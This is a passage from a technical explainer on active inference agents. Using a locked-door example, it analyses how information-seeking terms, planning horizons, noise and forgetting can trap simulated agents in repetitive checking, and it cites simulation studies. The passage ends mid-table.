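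Random choice breaks the loop, but it doesn't get the agent to the key efficiently. With a one-step horizon, going on and turning back are also tied at every step of the walk. If the key is ten steps away and the agent picks each option with equal probability, it needs 110 moves on average to reach it.

Implementations differ in how they use the probabilities to choose an action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) lists three rules: follow the most probable plan, draw a plan at random, or add up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and take the action with the highest total. With one-step plans, each action has only one plan, so the first and third rules choose the same action, and both produce the loop. Heins and colleagues' library uses the third rule by default, so the library's precision of 16 has no effect on a one-step agent unless the user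 switches on random choice.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* measured the effect of precision in its foraging environment, a five-by-five grid with two food sources. At a precision of 1 or less, the agent roamed over most of the grid and visited both sources in 80–85% of runs. At a precision of 10, it spent 99.8% of its time standing on one source and survived for about 4,900 steps on average, compared with about 540 at a precision of 0.5. Repetition helped the agent survive here, but at the locked door, high precision would hold it just as firmly to a check that does nothing for the task.

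### Soft, hard and intermediate goals

Besides scaling the preferences, a modeller can decide how sharply they single out the goal and whether they reward progress towards it. Torresan and colleagues compared these choices in a three-by-three grid, where the agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. "Hard" goals put nearly all the preference on a single tile, while "soft" goals also spread it over nearby tiles. "Goal shaping" adds an intermediate goal for each step along a path. The agents could see their position without noise but were uncertain about what their actions did and had to learn it.

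Shaped agents learned faster and succeeded more often. With hard goals and shaping, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Among the unshaped agents, those with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard goals. But the shaped agents settled on one route, while the unshaped agents found all six shortest routes and learned more about how the grid worked.

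The unshaped agents also gave good scores to some plans that failed. A vague prediction is closer to a sharp preference than a confident prediction of the wrong tile is, so its risk is lower. If the goal tile has a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight has 0.01, a plan that certainly ends on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.6 nats, while a plan equally likely to end on any of the nine has a risk of only 1.9. The agents therefore gave unfamiliar plans good scores until they had tried them. Torresan and colleagues' agents often reached the goal anyway because they added up probabilities across plans, and enough of the plans that worked began with the same moves.

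Torresan and colleagues did not test noisy checks, but the one-step condition suggests that an intermediate goal would get the agent to leave the door. If the agent slightly preferred being a step nearer the key, the first step of the walk would no longer be neutral. After three "locked" readings, any preference above 0.0024 nats would be enough to make it start walking. With a preference above 0.368 nats, it would start walking without checking the lock at all.

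## How planning ahead can count the same information more than once

Most of the agents so far planned one step ahead, so they scored only one check at a time. An agent that plans further ahead must also value a second or third check in the same plan. Standard EFE planning values each of these as if it were the first, so it can credit a plan with removing more uncertainty than the agent has.

### Scoring three checks in a row

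To score a plan, a standard planner starts from the agent's current belief and works through the actions in order. At each step it predicts the next state, predicts the observation, and computes the pragmatic and epistemic value of that observation. It then moves on to the next action without updating the belief on any imagined observation. In Wei's formal statement of the method, the belief that the planner carries forward is

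$$b_{\tau+1}(s')=\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a_\tau)\,b_\tau(s),$$

which contains no observation at all. This is open-loop planning: it ignores how future observations will change the agent's beliefs and later choices. Closed-loop planning takes both into account. According to Wei, the library of Heins and colleagues predicts future states in the open-loop way. The planner's last step is to add up the scores of all the steps, which is also how *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) defines the EFE of a plan.

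In the door example, the lock never changes, so the formula returns the same belief at every step. An agent that starts at 50:50 therefore scores all three imagined checks from 50:50, giving each 0.368 nats and the plan "check, check, check" 1.104. But the agent starts with only 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and three checks actually yield 0.368, 0.146 and 0.083 nats on average, or 0.598 in total. The planner has overestimated the information by 85%. A plan of ten checks would get 3.68 nats, more than five times the agent's initial uncertainty.

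The error arises because the readings overlap. Once the agent has seen one reading, it can partly predict the next, since two readings agree 82% of the time. The planner misses this and treats them as unrelated. For $n$ readings whose errors are independent, the amount it overcounts is

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{n} I(s;o_\tau)-I(s;o_1,\dots,o_n)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{n}H[q(o_\tau)]-H[q(o_1,\dots,o_n)].$$

The ambiguity terms cancel, leaving the redundancy between the readings. For three checks, the separate entropies add up to 2.079 nats while the joint entropy is 1.573 nats, so the overcount is 0.506 nats.

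Adding the gains is correct when each check is about something different. If there were three doors with unrelated locks, checking each door once would yield 1.104 nats in total. The standard planner assigns the same total to checking one door three times, so it ranks the two plans equally.

### Replanning limits the damage

The agent carries out only the first check of its plan, then replans from its updated belief. With three doors, it would now find the other two more informative than the one it has just checked. With a single door, the credit for three more checks shrinks as one kind of reading pulls ahead of the other:

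| Lead of one reading over the other | Residual uncertainty (nats) | Credit for three more checks | Average information they really yield | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.104 | 0.598 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.439 | 0.271 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0072 | 0.0068 | 5% |

The overcount shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. Near certainty, the value of a check is roughly proportional to the remaining doubt. A reading may raise or lower that doubt, but under Bayes' rule the average doubt after a reading equals the doubt before it, so the later checks in a plan are actually worth almost as much as the first.

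The amount of extra checking depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose using the key takes three steps, the agent plans three steps ahead, and it cannot push the door. It must choose between fetching the key and spending all three steps on checks. If getting through is worth 0.8 nats, an agent that counted correctly would fetch the key at once, because three checks are worth only 0.598. The standard agent values them at 1.104, so it checks. After one reading, that value drops to 0.439 and the agent goes for the key, having made one unnecessary check. If getting through is worth 0.3 nats, an agent that counted correctly would check exactly once, while the standard agent keeps checking until one answer leads by two readings, which takes 2.4 checks on average.

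A utility of 3 nats, as in the earlier examples, would prevent the error here, but not over a longer horizon. If the key takes ten steps to reach and the agent plans ten steps ahead, it credits ten checks with 3.68 nats, so it prefers checking to fetching the key. After one reading, the lead is one and the credit for ten checks falls to 1.46 nats, so the agent sets off. The walk and the horizon would both have to be at least 21 steps long for the agent to keep checking with a lead of one, 144 steps with a lead of two, and about 1,250 with a lead of three. Overcounting can therefore prolong the checking, but for any fixed horizon that includes the open door, the credit eventually falls below the value of getting through.

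### Updating beliefs inside the imagined future

*Sophisticated Inference* changes the planner so that it also imagines how the agent would learn. ("Sophisticated" is a term from economics for having beliefs about beliefs.) For each action, the planner considers every observation that might follow, updates the belief as if that observation had arrived, and scores the next action from the updated belief. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) writes the score in terms of utility and information gain. With $U_a(b)$ and $I_a(b)$ as before, and $b_o$ for the belief after observation $o$, it becomes

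$$G(b,a)=-U_a(b)-I_a(b)+\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid b,a)}\Big[\sum_{a'}q(a'\mid b_o)\,G(b_o,a')\Big].$$

The last term is the average EFE of the agent's next action, with each possible action $a'$ weighted by the probability that the agent would choose it if it held belief $b_o$. The term is zero at the end of the planning horizon.

For three checks at the door, the recursion assigns 0.368 nats to the first. Either imagined reading makes the agent 90% sure, so the second check adds 0.146 nats. There is an 82% chance that the first two readings agree, in which case the third check adds 0.021 nats, and an 18% chance that they disagree, in which case it adds 0.368. The third check therefore adds 0.083 nats on average, and the total is 0.598 nats, the amount that three checks actually provide.

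A planner can also avoid double counting without simulating the agent's later choices. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) defines the epistemic term as the information that the whole sequence of future observations gives about the whole sequence of states. Three checks again score 0.598 nats, but a plan is still a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't include an instruction such as "push if the reading is 'unlocked'".

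The difference is large when checking is useful. With a utility of 3 for getting through, −4 for a failed push, and no key available, the standard planner scores "check, then push" at 0.561 nats, made up of 0.368 for the check and 0.193 for a push with 50:50 beliefs about the lock. Joint counting lowers the total to 0.193, the same as pushing at once, because the push would reveal the lock's state anyway. The recursion lets the agent push after "unlocked" and check again after "locked". If it takes the better action each time, starting with a check is worth 1.75 nats.

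Updating beliefs inside the plan stops an agent from overvaluing repeated checks, but it can also raise the value the agent assigns to the first check. It also does not remove loops caused by a short planning horizon, and Wei notes that information can still distract an agent with weak preferences.

### How long the T-maze agents kept visiting the cue

*Sophisticated Inference* tests the method on a simulated rat in the same kind of T-maze as the 2016 simulations, except that the cue is right only 95% of the time. The reward again stays in one arm after the first few of 32 trials, so the rat should eventually skip the cue and go straight to that arm.

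With a planning horizon of two, the sophisticated agent made that switch at trial 16, while an agent that looked only one move ahead made it at trial 10. The two-step agent gathered information for longer because it could foresee both the information and the better choice it would allow. The one-step agent could foresee only the information, and even in the early trials it gave a substantial probability to staying in the centre.

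When visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1, the agent with a planning horizon of two steps switched at trial 12. The one-step agent never left the centre, because when the agent's beliefs are at 50:50, a 95% accurate cue provides only 0.495 nats of information, which is less than the penalty.

These simulations do not show how much overcounting matters, because the "unsophisticated" agent plans only one step ahead and so never plans a second look that it could overvalue. Testing this would require an agent that scores fixed sequences of two moves. That agent would credit a second look at the cue with another 0.495 nats, although the look is worth only 0.115. The simulations are better evidence about planning depth, since the deeper planner gathered information for longer.

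### The cost of branching, and why a table of states is not enough

Imagining every observation takes a lot of computation, because each further step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions times the number of possible outcomes. For a problem with 8 actions, 100 hidden states and a horizon of 15 steps, *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference* (Paul, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of about $3.5\times10^{15}$ calculations for scoring fixed plans and about $3.5\times10^{43}$ for sophisticated inference.

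*Sophisticated Inference* avoids most of this by abandoning any branch with a probability below 1/16. In an eight-by-eight maze with five actions, a four-step horizon allows about $10^{10}$ paths, but the planner usually evaluates only several hundred, which takes a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. Few outcomes are plausible because the rat in that maze always knows where it is. A noisy sensor keeps more branches open, because the chance of a contrary reading at the door never falls below 10%. With a 95% sensor, that chance would fall below 1/16 after two agreeing readings, and the planner would stop considering the branch in which the agent starts to doubt its conclusion. Paul and colleagues warn that such pruning can also make the planner miss preferred outcomes further ahead.

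Planners usually avoid a large search by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores the best achievable value for each state so that no subproblem is solved twice. This requires a state to have the same value however the agent reached it. EFE doesn't meet that condition because it includes information gain, which depends on what the agent believes. When the door is locked, the table has only one entry for that state, but the next check is worth 0.368 nats if the agent has not checked yet and 0.0024 nats after three "locked" readings.

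Paul and colleagues propose a backward method in which the computation needed grows only linearly with the number of steps, states and actions. For simplicity, they derive it with the risk term alone and leave out ambiguity. Their table has entries for observations, not beliefs, so a "locked" reading at a given step would lead to the same entry whether or not earlier readings had agreed with it.

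Dynamic programming works again if each entry stands for a belief. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, set out the general conditions. The agent's prospects and rewards must both depend on the past only through a summary that it can update step by step. In partially observed problems, the belief can be that summary. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, prove that a recursion of this kind holds for EFE in tasks where checks leave the hidden state unchanged. In the door example, this takes little computation because only the lead matters, and $n$ checks can produce only $n+1$ different beliefs. In larger problems, the number of possible beliefs can grow very quickly.

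### Plans that depend on the state reached

A planner can also represent later choices without searching a tree. In *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026), the agent infers its future states and actions together, as one joint probability distribution. This distribution specifies what the agent would do in each state it might reach. If the distribution treats actions and states as independent, the plan becomes a fixed sequence of actions again.

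They tested this in a maze with five positions in a ring, one of which holds the reward. The agent knows that it is one of two positions, and a perfectly reliable cue shows which. But leaving the cue puts the agent at a random position, so no fixed sequence of moves is right every time. The correct goal earns 1 and the wrong one −1, provided that a knob controlling the reliability of movement is at its highest setting. By turning the knob down, the agent can settle for a safe outcome worth 0.33. Each method had 100 episodes and a planning horizon of three:

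| Method | Rewards information | Later actions depend on the state reached | Episodes with a cue visit | Episodes ending at the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inference without epistemic terms, corrected for optimism | no | yes | 0% | 44% |
| Standard EFE planning | yes | no | 55% | 12% |
| Epistemic terms, actions independent of states | yes | no | 100% | 1% |
| Sophisticated inference | yes | yes | 100% | 95% |
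| Joint inference with epistemic terms | yes | yes | 100% | 98% |

The agent with independent actions visited the cue in every episode but almost never reached the goal, even though it updated its beliefs and replanned after each real observation. Nuijten and de Vries recorded whether each episode included a cue visit, but not how many, so their results don't show whether this agent kept returning to the cue. The maze shows that a planner has to represent how it will use information, but it doesn't test whether the planner counts that information only once.

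### Overcounting in learned world models

An agent can plan actions that respond to the state it reaches and still count the same information more than once. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) describes one such agent. The agent learns a neural-network model of its environment from scratch, then improves its plans by gradient descent through that model. Later actions in a plan can adjust to the simulated state. The agent seeks information about the model's parameters, called novelty. It computes the gain at each step of a plan under the same belief about those parameters, so if a plan stays in one region for ten steps, the agent counts that region's information ten times.

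The overcount is easy to calculate because the agent is uncertain only about the last layer of its networks. Let $k$ be the ratio of the model's uncertainty at some point to the noise. For each quantity the model predicts, the agent counts $\tfrac{n}{2}\ln(1+k)$ nats of information from $n$ visits to that point, but together the visits provide only $\tfrac12\ln(1+nk)$. With $k=1$, it counts 1.04 nats for three visits that provide 0.69. With $k=0.01$, it counts 0.0149 nats for three visits that provide 0.0148. As in the door example, the overcount is large while the agent knows little and almost disappears once it has learned.

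Replanning protects less against double counting here because this agent retrains its model only every 100 steps, whereas the door agent updates its belief after every reading. Between retrainings, the agent replans at every step but its belief about the parameters stays the same, so it assigns a region it has just visited the same information gain as before. Nuijten and de Vries suggest updating that belief after every observation. They also propose computing the information gain jointly over the whole trajectory, which they expect to make exploration more efficient. They have not yet tried either change.

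The agent did well despite the overcounting. In its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a pole on a cart upright for 89%. On three of the four problems, it never reached the goal in the tenth episode without the epistemic terms. It also showed no sign of growing more distracted over time. In runs of 100 episodes, the share of time the pendulum was upright rose from 73% in the tenth episode to 82% in the last ten.

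The strength of the preferences helps explain this. The agent preferred the goal to everything else by about 7 nats, while the epistemic terms added only about 0.03 nats per step by the tenth episode on the pendulum. Nuijten and de Vries also ran three of the problems with preferences reduced to as little as a tenth of their original strength, and the agent still succeeded in every run.

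## What keeps uncertainty from shrinking

In the locked-door example, each reading that agrees with the earlier ones reduces the incentive to check again, which soon becomes tiny. This assumes that the lock never changes, the agent's estimate of its sensor's accuracy is correct, the agent forgets nothing, and its program actually computes information gain. If any of these assumptions fails, the incentive can fade much more slowly or level off above zero.

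### A lock that can change

Suppose the door switches between locked and unlocked with a probability of 5% at each step, and the agent knows this. Between readings, its belief $b$ in "locked" slides back towards 50:50. Just before the next reading, the belief is

$$p=0.95\,b+0.05\,(1-b)=0.05+0.9\,b.$$

A "locked" reading then raises $p$ to $b=0.9p/(0.1+0.8p)$. Over a long run of "locked" readings, the agent's confidence settles into a cycle in which each reading raises it by as much as it falls between readings. Substituting one equation into the other gives $0.8p^2-0.75p-0.005=0$, so $p$ is about 0.944. The agent is 99.3% sure just after each reading and 94.4% sure just before the next one.

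The value of the next check starts at 0.368 nats and falls to 0.192, 0.102 and 0.090 after one, two and three "locked" readings. It then stays at 0.088 nats however many more readings agree. At a door that never changes, the third check is already worth only 0.021. The floor depends on how often the door switches:

| Chance of switching per step | Belief in "locked" just before a reading | Lowest value of the next check (nats) |
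|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0020 |
| 1% | 0.989 | 0.019 |
| 5% | 0.944 | 0.088 |
| 20% | 0.782 | 0.263 |

When the chance of switching is small, the floor in nats is about twice that chance. These values assume that every reading agrees with the ones before it. For a door with a 5% chance of switching, the next reading has a 14% chance of disagreeing, which would raise the value of the check after it to 0.344 nats.

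Small penalties no longer end the checking. With a penalty of 0.01 nats per check and no better action available, the agent at the unchanging door stopped once one reading outnumbered the other by three. At the 5% door, it never stops under the same penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 nats, it pauses after three "locked" readings, but one step without a reading raises the value of a check to 0.148 nats, so it settles into checking every other step.

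A planner that doesn't update its beliefs inside a plan does worse when the door can change than when it can't, because the imagined uncertainty grows with every step. Even after a long run of agreeing readings, it values three more checks at 0.43 nats and twelve at 3.12. If the key takes twelve steps to use and getting through is worth 3 nats, this agent keeps checking and never fetches the key. With the unchanging door, a few more agreeing readings always ended the delay.

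Change that the agent can't predict keeps its uncertainty from shrinking. *Reclaiming saliency* (2022) gives the example of a watch. Once you have looked at it, you gain little by looking again, because you know how the time will change.

### When monitoring is reasonable

Rechecking a changing state is often sensible. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, simulated an eye looking around a scene with four stimuli, each of which could change identity. The agent had no preferences, so information alone determined where it looked. A location became less appealing just after the agent looked at it, then slowly regained its appeal as a change became more likely. The agent returned sooner to stimuli it believed were more changeable.

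Such monitoring can be useful for maintaining a bridge. In *Active Digital Twins via Active Inference* (Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues, 2025), an agent tracks hidden damage in a simulation of a Swedish railway bridge and decides when to restrict traffic or carry out repairs. It can also pay for a better sensor reading. In one run described in detail, the agent bought readings when its uncertainty rose, including just before two expensive repairs.

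Over 200 runs of 60 steps, the agent with the full EFE never failed, while an agent with only the pragmatic term failed in 72 of them. The second agent also couldn't take a better reading, so the comparison doesn't isolate the epistemic term, although Torzoni and colleagues argue that a purely pragmatic agent wouldn't have used that option. In a further run, the agent also learned how damage progresses and then needed fewer extra readings.

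In bandit problems, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (2021) found that active inference generally did better than two strong machine learning algorithms when the payoffs could switch.

Whether it is reasonable to keep checking the door depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose there is no key, a failed push has a utility of −4, and getting through has a utility of 3. If the door is locked but sometimes unlocks itself, the agent should keep checking. Even after a long run of "locked" readings, two "unlocked" readings in a row raise its belief that the door is unlocked to 84%, which is enough to make pushing worthwhile. If a key is available and worth the walk, the same checking is a loop, because the key works whether or not the door is locked and the agent could be fetching it instead.

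An agent can also get stuck in a checking loop because it is wrong about the world. The 0.088 nats come from the agent's *model* of the door. If the agent believes the lock has a 5% chance of switching when it is in fact rusted in place, it has the same incentive to check. Parr and Friston make this point about salience, their word for the epistemic value of a place to look, which they describe as a property of both the world and the agent's beliefs about it. They also derive rules by which an agent can learn how changeable its surroundings are. With these rules, an agent at the rusted lock could gradually lower the floor.

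### Distrusting a good sensor

Now let the lock stay fixed again, but let the agent believe that its 90% sensor is right only 60% of the time. Each "locked" reading then multiplies its odds on "locked" by 1.5 instead of nine. To be 99% sure it needs odds of 99 to 1, and so a lead of

$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.5}\approx 11.3,$$

which means 12 net agreeing readings. With the right accuracy, the same formula gives 2.1, or 3 readings. Because the sensor is really right 90% of the time, the agent takes about 15 checks on average to reach a lead of 12, compared with 3.7 for a lead of three.

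The distrustful agent values its first check at only 0.020 nats, so a penalty of 0.03 nats would stop it from using a good sensor at all. But that value falls slowly, and after three agreeing readings it is still 0.014 nats, about six times what it would be for an agent that judged the sensor correctly. With a penalty of 0.01 nats per check, the distrustful agent stops at a lead of five instead of three.

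Distrusting the sensor doesn't by itself keep uncertainty from shrinking, but it does more harm when the door can also change. If the agent believes the sensor is 60% accurate and the door has a 5% chance of switching, even an endless run of "locked" readings leaves it no more than 91% sure. An agent told to check until it is 99% sure would then check forever. If it knew the sensor's true accuracy, it would reach 99% even with the changing door.

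An agent can detect a wrong estimate of its sensor's accuracy from how often the readings agree. If the lock's state doesn't change, two readings from a 90% sensor agree 82% of the time, while two from a 60% sensor agree only 52% of the time. An agent that can revise its estimate should soon notice the error, but one with a fixed estimate can't correct it. Parr and Friston's learning rules also cover sensor precision. In their simulations, the agent looked less often at places where it believed its vision was poor, so when there are several things to look at, an agent may neglect the ones it distrusts its readings of instead of checking them repeatedly.

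An overconfident agent, by contrast, does not check. Engström and colleagues simulated a driver who normally moves left to see whether a pedestrian is hidden from view. When they made the simulated driver falsely certain that nobody was there, looking had no expected information gain, and the driver went straight on.

### Forgetting

Forgetting can have the same effect on an agent's belief as a changing door. Suppose the lock is fixed, but between checks the agent's belief moves a tenth of the way back to 50:50. If the belief was $b$ after the last reading, it is $0.9b+0.05$ before the next one, exactly as for a door that has a 5% chance of switching between checks. The floor is therefore again 0.088 nats. Clinical accounts of persistent doubt are separate from this result and rest on their own evidence.

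Forgetting also affects novelty (information about the model's parameters). Active inference agents usually learn these parameters by counting how often each reading occurs in each state, then using the proportions of the counts as estimated probabilities. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* explains that the novelty term uses the inverse of the counts, so novelty is small once the agent has seen a lot.

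Suppose the agent knows the door is locked but has to learn how often the sensor reads "locked" in that case. It starts with a count of one for each reading. The first check has a novelty of 0.193 nats. After 20 checks, of which 18 read "locked", the novelty of the next check is 0.021 nats, and after $N$ checks it is roughly $1/(2N)$.

Without forgetting, the counts only grow. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* notes that this suits a relatively constant environment. If the environment changes, large counts make beliefs slow to change with it. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) warns that beliefs become entrenched with experience unless the modeller adds decay.

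One of the learning rules in *Active inference and the two-step task* pulls the counts back towards their starting values at every step. The rule can apply to actions the agent isn't taking, in which case the agent gradually loses confidence in what it knows about them.

If the agent forgets a fraction $\nu$ of what it has counted at each step and adds one new observation, the total $x$ that it has learned settles where

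$$x=(1-\nu)\,x+1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{\nu}.$$

With $\nu=0.05$, the agent never has more than 20 observations' worth of experience. Its thousandth check of the sensor still has a novelty of about 0.021 nats, compared with about 0.0005 without forgetting. While the agent leaves the sensor alone, the novelty climbs back towards 0.193.

Novelty can persist without forgetting if the agent keeps encountering new observations. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, study agents that learn to group many detailed states into a few abstract ones and are curious about which detailed states each group contains. They prove that such an agent can prefer a worse action because it yields many distinct observations, each of which starts with a low count. The lost reward grows in proportion to the number of episodes, provided there are at least about twice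 as many states as episodes, so that new observations don't run out. The lock sensor has only two readings, so it can't keep producing new observations.

The same paper also gives a reason not to blame novelty for every failure. When nothing is forgotten, novelty about the effects of actions falls as $1/N$, while the error in an estimated value falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. An agent with a fixed weight on novelty may therefore stop exploring too early and never return to the best action.

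### Why prediction error rewards noise

Exact information gain is expensive to compute in large models, so programs often compute something simpler. One common choice is prediction error: the agent gets a bonus for observations that it failed to predict. If error is measured as surprise, $-\ln q(o)$, the bonus that the agent expects from a check is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}[-\ln q(o)]=H[q(o)]=\text{information gain}+\text{ambiguity}.$$

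An agent rewarded for prediction error is therefore also rewarded for sensor noise. Even when it is already certain the door is locked, it expects 0.325 nats of surprise from the next check, because the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. This floor is almost four times as high as the one at the 5% door, and it remains even if the lock never changes and the agent's belief is correct. A broken sensor that gives random readings yields more, 0.693 nats per check, for as long as the agent keeps checking.

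More training doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid world in which half the cells show a fresh random pattern of 200 binary pixels at every visit. The best possible prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which leaves an error of $0.5\sqrt{200}$, about 7.07, however long the model trains.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can operate with a remote control. The remote control is closer to checking a lock, because the agent has to act each time to get the noise. *CIG* (2026) builds test environments in which the agent's own actions produce the noise. In one of them, pressing the centre button of a puzzle also changes a robot's colour at random, so an agent that seeks prediction error could keep pressing that button instead of exploring the rest of the puzzle.

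### How ensemble disagreement differs

Another stand-in is to train several networks on the same task and give a bonus where their predictions disagree. This handles pure noise much better. Suppose each network estimates how often the broken sensor shows "locked" from its own sample of $n$ readings. The estimates scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 5 percentage points after 100 readings and 0.5 after 10,000. The readings remain unpredictable, but the bonus shrinks because the networks' estimates converge.

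Disagreement of this kind resembles novelty, since it reflects what the networks haven't yet learned about how the world works, but it can miss uncertainty about the present state. Suppose every network has learned that the lock sensor is right 90% of the time and that half of all doors are locked. At a new door, they all predict a "locked" reading with a probability of 50%. Because they agree completely, the first check gets no bonus, although it would reduce uncertainty about the lock by 0.368 nats on average.

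Prediction networks can also make the same error, in which case their disagreement doesn't reveal it. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a driving agent that used the disagreement among five prediction networks as its epistemic term. The agent's imagined futures gradually lost track of obstacles that its model had recognised from the camera images. All five networks lost the obstacles in the same way, so their disagreement gave the agent no signal to look again. The disagreement scored 0.52 as a detector of obstacles, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without access to the obstacles' coordinates, the agent avoided none of them. The result comes from a single trained model, so it shows that the failure can happen but is little evidence of how common it is.

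### Curiosity traps in a maze

*Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) tests whether learned agents can ignore noise in practice. It compares prediction-error curiosity with hidden-state curiosity, which is closer to epistemic value. Each agent has a recurrent neural network that forms a belief about a hidden state before and after each observation. Prediction-error curiosity rewards the agent when it predicts the image badly. Hidden-state curiosity rewards it according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs. If the network expects noise, a noisy image needn't change its belief, so the hidden-state reward can be zero.

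The agents, simulated as ducks, had to find the best exit from a maze. In the first maze, a nearby exit on the left always gave a reward of 1, while a more distant exit on the right, behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In half the experiments, walls near the worse exit changed to random colours at every step, as a "curiosity trap". Tinker and colleagues trained 360 agents of each of six types in each condition: agents with no curiosity or one of the two kinds of curiosity, each with and without a bonus for varied actions.

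With the traps in place, agents with prediction-error curiosity chose the right-hand exit significantly less often in their last ten episodes. Some of those that also had the bonus for varied actions only walked in circles, fixated on the changing walls. The traps did no measurable harm to agents with hidden-state curiosity. In a second experiment, the agents moved through three mazes of increasing size. The traps harmed agents that had only prediction-error curiosity in all three mazes, and those that also had the bonus for varied actions in the first and third. They again did no measurable harm to agents with hidden-state curiosity.

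Hidden-state curiosity helped even without traps, so the resistance to noise didn't come from a lack of curiosity. But the settings took extensive trial and error to find, and Tinker and colleagues leave open how the strength of the curiosity reward affects the result. The noise from the coloured walls carried no information about anything that mattered, whereas each reading from the lock sensor is part noise and part evidence. The experiment supports the claim that pure noise needn't attract an agent that values changes in belief, though it doesn't test whether such an agent would check a noisy but useful sensor too often.

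### A deep agent that repeated one action

An epistemic term can also go wrong by making the agent avoid information. *Deconstructing deep active inference* compares two neural-network agents that are identical except that one minimises EFE and the other only maximises reward. Each sees an image of a shape and can move it up, down, left or right. To succeed, the agent has to move the shape across the bottom edge near the corner assigned to that shape. Crossing in the middle earns zero, and failing to cross within 50 moves earns −1.

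The reward-only agent used left and right and solved the task under two of three rules for selecting actions. The EFE agent failed under all three and soon chose "down" almost every time. In another test, the agents maximised reward alone for 200,000 training steps before the experimenters added a fraction of the epistemic term. Even 1% of it cut the reward drastically.

The cause lies in how the program approximates the term. The agent has one network that predicts the next hidden state and another that infers it from the image once it arrives. The score contains the divergence between the two,

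$$G\approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{predicted}}(s)\,\|\,q_{\text{inferred}}(s)\big)-\text{reward}.$$

The agent minimises $G$, so it prefers actions that lead to images it has fully predicted. In the exact EFE, by contrast, the expected change in belief has a *minus* sign.

In the door example, exact EFE gives the first check a bonus of 0.368 nats when the belief is 50:50. The approximation instead gives it a penalty of 0.511 nats, which is the difference it computes between the predicted belief of 0.5 and the inferred belief of 0.9 after either reading. An agent using this score would prefer not to check the lock, even though checking with a broken sensor would carry no penalty.

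The more often the agent moves the shape down, the better it predicts the result and the smaller the penalty, which makes it more likely to move down again. The longer first version of *Deconstructing deep active inference* reports that the EFE agent's prediction network was confident only about "down". Down is also the best single action to repeat, because the shapes start on the left as often as on the right and the average reward for crossing is zero.

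If this explanation is right, stronger preferences should drown out the harmful term, and they largely did. The experimenters multiplied the reward by increasing amounts and repeated the test with a deeper network for predicting the scores. A performance of 1 is close to perfect:

| Weight on reward | Reward-only agent | EFE agent | Reward-only agent, deeper network | EFE agent, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
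| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The smaller network had trouble predicting such large rewards, which is why even the reward-only agent got worse.

This failure isn't general to deep active inference. *Deconstructing deep active inference* reports that an earlier agent, which computes EFE differently, solves the same task. The failure also has a different cause from the door loop, although both agents repeat one action and neglect their task. The door agent keeps checking because it still expects to learn a little from each check, and a perfect sensor would end the loop after one reading. The deep agent repeats "down" because it expects to learn almost nothing, and a better sensor wouldn't change that preference.

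## Why gaining information is not the same as solving the task

An active inference agent can calculate information gain exactly and still misjudge how much a check will help with its task. Information gain measures how much a check is expected to change the agent's beliefs. The check helps with the task only if the new beliefs lead the agent to a better action.

### The value of information

Decision theorists measure that benefit as the value of information. Ronald Howard defined it in 1966 as the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved before choosing. Wei uses the version for observations that may be wrong:

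$$\mathrm{VOI}=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o)\,\max_a\sum_s q(s\mid o)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{look, then choose}}-\underbrace{\max_a\sum_s q(s)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{choose now}}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the reading. It is zero if the same action is best whatever the reading is.

Suppose walking to the key carries a penalty of 1. A failed push also carries a penalty of 1, and the agent then has to fetch the key anyway. If the agent's belief in "locked" is $b$, the average penalty is $2b$ for pushing and 1 for fetching the key, so the agent should push when $b$ is below 0.5 and fetch the key when it is above 0.5. At 0.5, both options have an average penalty of 1. If the agent checks first at that belief, it fetches the key after a "locked" reading, with a penalty of 1, and pushes after an "unlocked" reading, with an average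 penalty of 0.2. The overall average is 0.6, so the check is worth 0.4.

The picture changes once one kind of reading is ahead:

| Lead of "locked" readings | Belief in "locked" | Information gain of the next check (nats) | Value of one more check | Highest cost per check worth paying if the agent can go on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
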